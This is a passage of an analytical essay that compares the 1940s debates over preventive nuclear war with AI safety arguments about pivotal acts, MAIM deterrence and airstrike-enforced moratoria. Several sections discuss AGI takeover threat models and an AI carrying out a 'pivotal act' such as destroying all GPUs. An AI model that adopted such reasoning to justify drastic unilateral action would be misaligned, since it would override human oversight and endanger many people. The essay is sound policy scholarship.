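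The argument works only if not issuing the ultimatum was a failure, and several readers denied that it was. One said that Gwern was really proposing to take over the world, because the United States would have needed inspectors in every research institution, among its allies as well as its rivals, and the will to destroy anyone who openly resisted. It would have had to keep this up until nuclear weapons stopped being dangerous, "that is to say, forever". Gwern replied that inspectors could concentrate on a few bottlenecks, such as uranium ore, specialised equipment and the few people with the right skills. That is a reasonable answer about inspection, but it does much less to solve the problem of enforcement, because somebody would still have had to be ready to attack each new country that refused.

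Other readers expected the ultimatum to lead to war. One supporter of the plan suggested that a threat to kill Stalin personally would have made him comply, at least officially. An opponent replied that Saddam Hussein had faced a similar threat over inspections and did not give way. He argued that Stalin might have seen calling the bluff as the only way to avoid subjugation, since his enemy had few bombs and uncertain means of delivering them, the inspectors would certainly spy, and one concession would invite the next demand. Gwern answered that Saddam had a special reason to think the Americans were bluffing, because he believed they needed him against Iran, and that Stalin had no such reason and would probably have lost the war. That may be right, but Stalin had the Red Army within reach of Western Europe, which gave him a different reason to doubt that Washington would carry out its threat.

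Another commenter pointed out that von Neumann wanted a surprise attack, while the position Gwern gave him was closer to Russell's ultimatum. The commenter had found no prominent figure of the time who proposed exactly what Gwern's genius proposes, a nuclear threat meant only to stop the bomb from spreading. The correction weakens the parable, because an ultimatum leaves the rival a way out, and politicians who ignore a proposal for one look more negligent than politicians who decline to launch a surprise attack. Gwern's picture of inertia is also hard to reconcile with the Baruch Plan and the paper by Nitze's group, which show that officials did consider the question, though they may have judged it badly.

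One critic thought that if American leaders had reached the right decision through inertia, that counted in favor of inertia. In his best reply, Gwern compared this use of hindsight to citing a winning ticket as an argument for playing the lottery. He thought that an ultimatum would have been dangerous but the Cold War was extremely dangerous, and that few of his critics were comparing the two.

### Was it a costly mistake?

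The same disagreement came up in 2018, when Christiano used the bomb as an example of sudden technological change in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. He roughly estimated that the bomb took about four years to develop and another four to become substantially cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect, while the economy took about twenty years to double. He thought a four-year lead was a decisive strategic advantage, guessed that two years would not have been enough, and asked people who knew the history to correct him. In the comments he wrote that the United States probably did have a decisive advantage, and could have stopped the Soviet programme, "but didn't push it".

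Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about ethics and decision theory, guessed that the United States held back because killing millions of people outside self-defence was politically unacceptable. He reasoned that if Americans would have endorsed a strike or a threat on full reflection, whether for their own advantage or to reduce the danger to humanity, then they had lost a great deal through moral confusion. He asked Christiano how large that loss was or, if von Neumann had been wrong, how bad it would have been to follow his advice.

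Dai's question left open who had been right. He worried more broadly that people with powerful AI might make equally large mistakes because nobody had worked out the philosophy. Christiano accepted the case as a reasonable example of that problem but thought the problem was smaller. He guessed that poor understanding of values reduces the value of the future by one or two percent per doubling, presumably of the economy, compared with ten to twenty percent for AI risk itself. He called these numbers "very made up" and gave none for the decision not to attack.

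Others in the thread denied that the United States had held a decisive advantage it could use. They cited its small stockpile and its slow bombers, which would have had to get past jet fighters. One added that American planners could not have known what advantage they had, since they had no idea that the monopoly would last exactly four years and could not have found every site of a dispersed, secret Soviet programme. A defender of the decisive-advantage view replied that American forces were this limited because the country had chosen not to exploit its lead. He thought that if wartime production and air campaigns had continued after 1945, a few successful missions against the Soviet capital and the main centres of war production would have been enough.

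He has a point about the stockpile, but even with more bombs, the air force would not have known where to drop them. Another commenter thought the delay between inventing the bomb and mass-producing it made the case a poor guide to AI, since software is easy to copy. If that is right, a lead in AI could become usable much sooner than the American lead did, at least for a developer with enough computers to run the copies.

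### Comparing the expected losses

Much of this argument comes down to a few quantities. Let an attack now cost N lives and remove the later danger with probability s. Let waiting carry a probability p of a war that costs W lives. (This p is the chance of a later war, which was q in the inequality for Russell's ultimatum.) If the attack fails, assume the danger stays as it was. The expected losses are then

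attack: N + (1 − s) × p × W

wait: p × W

and the attack has the lower expected loss only if

N < s × p × W.

The numbers below are purely illustrative, with deaths in millions.

| N | W | s | p | s × p × W | Expected loss, attack | Expected loss, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 200 | 70 | 250 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 75 | 175 | 150 |
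| 20 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 125 |

If the attack would kill 20 million people now and a later war would kill 500 million, attacking is much better than waiting when the attack would probably work and the later war is as likely as not (20 against 200). Attacking is worse when it has only an even chance of working and the later war is unlikely (20 against 12.5). In the third row, the attack also sets off a long conventional war in Europe, and waiting is better even though the chance of a later nuclear war is 30 percent. In the last row, the later war kills roughly everyone alive in 1950, and attacking is better despite poor odds of success and a small p. A large enough W can outweigh almost any doubt about the other values, which is one reason the episode interests people who worry about human extinction.

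The Cold War's end without a nuclear war is only modest evidence that p was low, because a war with a fifty percent chance of happening is also avoided half the time. Suppose someone initially thinks p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5. After seeing peace, they should put the odds at about two to one in favour of the lower figure. Their average estimate of p falls from about 0.28 to about 0.21, which is still well above the levels at which an attack breaks even in the first two rows (0.05 and 0.08). Gwern went further and argued that if inertia had been the wrong choice, nobody would be here to argue about it. That is true only if the war would have killed nearly everyone, since a war that killed 500 million would have left many survivors who could blame Truman.

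Doing better requires looking at how close the two sides came to war, and people read that history differently. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, stresses that no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. This supports a lower p, although Gavin also concedes that there was such a threat in 1962. A commenter in the 2018 thread thought that von Neumann was "definitely right" if the chance of total war had been 90 percent and "totally nuts" if deterrence had made peace nearly certain. He also distrusted the record of near misses, because each side had reason to look quick to retaliate and to hide the safeguards that would have stopped it from doing so.

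The inequality also treats the attack as a single event. To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to stop Britain, France, China and every later candidate from getting the bomb, so s should be the chance of stopping all of them and N the harm from all the wars this took. A failed attack might also have made a second war more likely. Waiting could take several forms, and some of them, such as deterrence and arms control, could lower p.

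The formula also leaves out what other countries do once they know an attack is under consideration. They might strike first, as the National Security Council's planners feared in 1954. In *Is this rationality, or the politics of two-year-olds with nukes?*, a critic of Wei Dai made a broader version of this objection about a hypothetical country that threatens to attack any other that tries to build the bomb. The critic argued that a threatened country might pretend to back down while sharing its research with everyone else or stirring up rebellion, and that the threat would turn the whole world against the country that made it.

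Someone in the same exchange complained that it was unproductive to talk about "murdering millions" without comparing it with the horror of proliferation. That is fair if only the number of deaths matters. But many people think a government may not kill millions of civilians whose country has not attacked it, even to prevent more deaths later. They would not weigh the 20 million against the 500 million, and would consider a first strike wrong even in the case shown in the first row of the table.

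## The nuclear precedent in the dispute over pivotal acts, 2022–2026

Bostrom had asked whether the first group with a decisive lead in AI would stop everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that such a group would have to. *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) to kill everyone, and the case for a pivotal act comes near the start.

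### Yudkowsky's premises

Yudkowsky first argues that AI technology spreads quickly. GPUs, the chips that train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the big developers all agreed to hold back, that would only delay the danger, because weaker and weaker groups would catch up unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely. It also doesn't help if one careful developer builds something weak and safe, because somebody else will build something stronger.

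His premises match the steps of Russell's 1947 argument fairly closely:

| Russell, 1947 | Yudkowsky, 2022 |
|---|---|
| States with atomic bombs will sooner or later fight, and mankind cannot long survive it. | Several groups will soon be able to build AGI, and one of them will destroy the world. |
| Only a world authority with a monopoly of the worst weapons can prevent this. | Only an act that stops everyone else from building unaligned AGI can prevent this. |
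| The Soviet Union will join only under pressure. | Voluntary restraint only delays the danger. |
| The time for pressure is while one side has the bomb. | The time to act is while the number of groups with AGI is "few or one". |

Yudkowsky reasons as Russell did when he makes this case, but he doesn't mention Russell or the atomic monopoly. His nuclear comparison is with a reactor core, which melts down unless its designers actively keep it stable.

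The biggest difference between the arguments for preventive nuclear war and for a pivotal act is that the United States knew its bombs worked and would not attack the country on their own. Yudkowsky thinks an AGI strong enough for a pivotal act could also kill everyone, and that its builders would have to make it safe on the first serious attempt. The other side would also get no terms before a pivotal act, which makes it more like von Neumann's proposal than Russell's ultimatum.

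Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to give a rough idea of how powerful the AI would need to be. He believes all the known pivotal acts are too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss, so he doesn't say what he would really propose, which makes the potential harm hard to judge. He does say he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

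The expected-loss comparison for a first strike shows why he would accept such odds. If a later catastrophe is nearly certain and would kill all eight billion people alive, an act with an even chance of preventing it lowers expected deaths as long as it kills fewer than four billion people. If the chance of catastrophe is only ten percent, that limit falls to 400 million. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the catastrophe is, as it was with Russell.

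Another LessWrong discussion, *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, considered an act that would require no AI. One side doubted that the world would be better off ten years after such a strike. The other answered that if AI were six months to two years from killing everyone, ten years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to make it safe. Nuclear weapons are the means here rather than the precedent, but the question of what a delay would achieve also applies to the early proposals for preventive war. An American attack in 1948 might have delayed the Soviet bomb without preventing it, and the attackers would have needed a plan for using the delay.

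### When would it be necessary to strike first?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that nobody could defend themselves against a hostile AGI once it was running. A LessWrong writer later tried to work out what would have to be true of a conflict between advanced AIs for this to hold, and came up with three conditions:

- **Offence beats defence.** It is easier to destroy an opponent with some weapon than to protect against it.
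- **Intelligence outweighs material resources.** If two AIs fight with fleets of drones, for example, the smarter one wins even when the other has many more drones.
- **Starting costs are low.** Someone can develop and use the weapon cheaply or quietly, so that a ban would be hard to enforce.

On this account, a pivotal act is necessary if the third condition and at least one of the other two hold. The writer thinks this is likely because an attacker can choose where to attack and needs only one weapon that the defender can't stop. Even if defence had the advantage at first, the next generation of AI would soon discover new technologies that might reverse it.

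One reader objected that by this reasoning Russia should easily have crushed Ukraine, since it too could choose among many ways of attacking. The writer wasn't sure what to make of this, but suggested that most aggressors want to take over a country rather than annihilate it, and that Russia could annihilate Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

The writer cites nuclear weapons as an example of successful non-proliferation. These weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and elaborate factories, so countries have managed to limit them to about nine states. If anyone could make a nuclear explosion with household materials, there would be little hope of limiting their spread. By this reasoning, an attack was less necessary during the atomic monopoly than one might be with AI. But the cost of the bomb did not stop the Soviet Union, the one country that worried Russell and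 von Neumann, so high starting costs may keep weapons only from smaller powers.

The act the writer calls "preemptive" would be preventive, since it aims to stop the dangerous AI before anyone switches it on. A commenter suggested waiting until a hostile AI exists but has not yet gathered enough resources to do much harm. That would be closer to preemption and would spare projects that turned out to be harmless, but it would require someone to recognise a hostile AI in time.

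### The second-strike objection

Russell expected that a world with two nuclear powers would end in war, but it did not. The usual explanation is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after being attacked. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) credits it with keeping the superpowers out of total war. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani call it the central pillar of nuclear deterrence, but add that it doesn't rule out coercion or even war. If rivals with advanced AI could deter each other in the same way, the leader would have less reason to stop the others.

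Existing nuclear arsenals might make some pivotal acts harder to carry out. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AGI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon is writing about war between states, but a pivotal act that required one developer to override the governments of Russia and China would face the same problem.

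*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post that draws on Cold War history, offers a reply. Long-range missiles, hydrogen bombs and multiple-warhead missiles all put deterrence under strain. The post argues that a nuclear arsenal only gives a country time to build better protection against a first strike. A country whose AI is far behind would not do this fast enough, and would eventually lose its power to deter. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests a reason to doubt this forecast, since AI may help the side hiding weapons as much as the side looking for them. For instance, it could run large numbers of underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. A lead in finding the other side's weapons might then be short, and hard for either side to be sure of.

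None of this answers Yudkowsky's main worry. Deterrence works on leaders who fear retaliation, but he expects somebody to build an AI that nobody controls, probably by mistake. Threatening to retaliate would achieve little, because the developer would already be dead along with everyone else. The second-strike objection is a good reason for states not to attack each other out of fear of conquest, but it does little to address the risk of an accident.

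It also leaves out the early years. In 1954 U.S. planners still thought the Soviet Union was some years from being able to launch a crippling strike. For much of the first decade of the nuclear rivalry, then, the two sides did not yet both have secure retaliatory forces, and peace depended partly on the United States deciding not to attack.

### Critch's objections

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the intention to perform a pivotal act as much as to the act itself. In the first of two posts, he argued that a company planning to shut down its rivals by force would do damage long before it had the means to do so. It would have to hire people comfortable with an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world, other institutions would stop trusting it, and its own staff might be hard to trust. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) added that a laboratory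 known to be planning to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten other laboratories into racing to perform a pivotal act of their own.

Critch doesn't cite the nuclear case, though the National Security Council's planners had much the same worry about Soviet leaders in 1954. He is probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is less clear because, as one of his readers pointed out, AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to race.

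Critch also thought that the argument for pivotal acts contained a simple mistake, the assumption that the company with AGI must do everything itself. He argued that well before it had AGI, the company could show its AI's surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to bring in regulation. He wanted humanity to have methods of destroying the hardware behind a runaway AI in an emergency, but he did not want AI companies to control those methods.

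In the second post, Critch called this alternative a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable hardware running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several companies and states each built a part and installed it in their own territory. He thinks the second way is safer because the world changes piece by piece and nobody has to fear a sudden takeover. He grants that the coordination would be very hard and doesn't predict that it will succeed.

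Yudkowsky asked what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, what sort of violence Critch had in mind, and who would control it. He said he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vaguer. The challenge is fair, and the Baruch Plan had also faced it, over who would punish a state that broke the rules.

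The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that governments would act at all. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned it, despite many ideas for regulation and many frightening demonstrations. It should have been easier to restrict than AI, because everybody understands plagues and there is much less money in the research. Yudkowsky made the same point and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first. Wentworth later said he should lose some credit for this prediction, since within a year governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work.

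Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without comparing them with those of relying on governments. Wentworth thought a group was many times more likely to carry out a pivotal act if it planned to do so alone, even allowing for how others would react. He estimated neither probability, so the comparison still rested on intuition.

Other readers doubted that acting alone was any easier. An engineer brought up Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Two governments probably built the worm, which attacked one known type of equipment and may have destroyed only ten percent of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to reach every rival, including those whose machines were not connected to any network. American planners had a similar problem because they did not know how many reactors the Soviet Union was running.

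Another reader asked what the team would do after it succeeded, since every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories unless it could stop them. The team would more or less have to become a world government. One defender agreed that destroying the existing GPUs would not be a pivotal act unless something also prevented new ones from being made. Gwern's critics had raised the same problem about an American ultimatum.

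### MAIM and the monopolist as target

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They reversed the precedent by asking what rivals would do to the leader, rather than what the leader should do to its rivals, as Yudkowsky had asked. Hendrycks (2025) summarised the paper for LessWrong in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*.

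*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper argues that a state close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) threatens its rivals because it may be able to dominate everyone if it keeps control of the AI, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling the AI's training, then by open cyberattacks, and if necessary by physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state will try for a monopoly. Hendrycks uses the argument against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, whose data centres would be easy to find and hit.

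"Superintelligence Strategy" openly cites the nuclear case. It compares Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with mutual assured destruction, and it cites Russell to warn that rivals may attack whoever seeks a monopoly. It leaves out that the threat Russell proposed was conditional, which is a little odd because that would have helped its argument. MAIM is also a conditional threat, since a state that gives up its bid for dominance is left alone.

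Russell's example also fits their prediction poorly. He wanted the country with the nuclear monopoly to threaten the country without it, whereas MAIM depends on those who are behind attacking the leader, which the Soviet Union could not have done in 1946. His example does show that a thoughtful person with a horror of war can come to favour a preventive attack when the stakes seem high enough.

One reader of Hendrycks's post asked why the superpowers had never applied MAIM to nuclear weapons. The United States considered something similar but decided against it, partly because it did not know where all the Soviet nuclear plants were. Large data centres are easier to find. But another reader expected any state that understood the threat to put its computers deep underground and disconnect them from outside networks. A third doubted that cyberattacks could disable anything for more than a few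 weeks.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave the fullest criticism. Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. There is no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Each side would also watch the other with near paranoia.

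Mazarr's most damaging point is probably that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that waits too long may lose its chance to act, and the same pressure makes preventive wars tempting. MAIM sounds stable because it is compared with mutual assured destruction.

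The threshold problem also has a nuclear parallel. According to the Modern War Institute article, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the nuclear monopoly was over, even with debris from the 1949 Soviet test in hand. No comparable evidence would reveal that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself.

### A treaty enforced by airstrikes

Hendrycks's post reminded some readers of Yudkowsky, who had called for an international moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems in a 2023 article for TIME. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares also called for a treaty backed by force.

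This proposal is much closer to Russell's ultimatum than a pivotal act is. Governments would announce the rule in advance, and a country could avoid attack by obeying it. Like Russell, Yudkowsky hopes the threat will be enough but wants governments to carry it out if it isn't, and he thinks a war now would be better than what would otherwise follow.

Russell would have let the United States keep its bombs at least until international control was working, whereas a moratorium would also bind the countries that enforce it. That makes the moratorium fairer, and perhaps easier to accept. But Russell's ultimatum was addressed to a country without nuclear weapons. A rogue data centre might belong to a country with hundreds of them, and bombing the data centre could start the kind of war Russell was trying to prevent. One reader thought such threats would not be credible against Russia, since Western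 governments would not even send troops to Ukraine for fear of escalation.

In the discussion under Hendrycks's post, neither Yudkowsky's supporters nor his critics compare him with Russell. A reader who was critical of the TIME article finds its airstrike sentence not very different in substance from MAIM. He thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors presented the idea better, because they described steps short of war, while Yudkowsky said little about how to reach an agreement, track the chips or detect a violation.

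Another critic of MAIM does mention von Neumann. He argues that a first strike with AGI looks likely to succeed, and that several people have predicted one, in the form of a pivotal act or a takeover. By contrast, he says, only a few people, such as von Neumann, favoured a nuclear first strike before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and he knows of nobody who argued for one afterwards. But General Anderson did so in 1950, and von Neumann's best-known remark reportedly dates from the same year. People still proposed preventive war after the US monopoly had ended, which suggests that the temptation to strike might also persist after a rival's first success with AGI.

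### Preventive attack in recent security research

The security researchers Burdette and Demelash have since studied how likely such an attack is and what would push a state towards one. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This finding fits the 1940s better than MAIM does, since the Americans who favoured war wanted to keep a lead they already had.

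Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state might attack because it feared AI was about to give a rival the ability to launch a disarming first strike, even if no AI could do so. He describes three ways to avert an attack on AI projects: protect the projects well enough that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the other side something, such as shared technology, that makes peace more attractive. The threat of retaliation is the hardest to rely on, because the victim of a cyberattack or covert sabotage may not know who was responsible.

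In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller developed the first of these into a strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive the arrival of AGI whoever developed it first. They aim neither to win the race nor to slow it down. They also cite the nuclear case, but they draw their lesson from the later developments that stabilised the Cold War rather than from the atomic monopoly.

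Mazarr similarly proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and protect its own. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His plan doesn't require a way to stop rivals because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, in some fields years before others, so that no single moment gives anyone complete control. Yudkowsky expects a first critical attempt that will kill everyone if it fails, so in his view a country prepared to withstand a rival's success would still have no defence if the rival's attempt failed.
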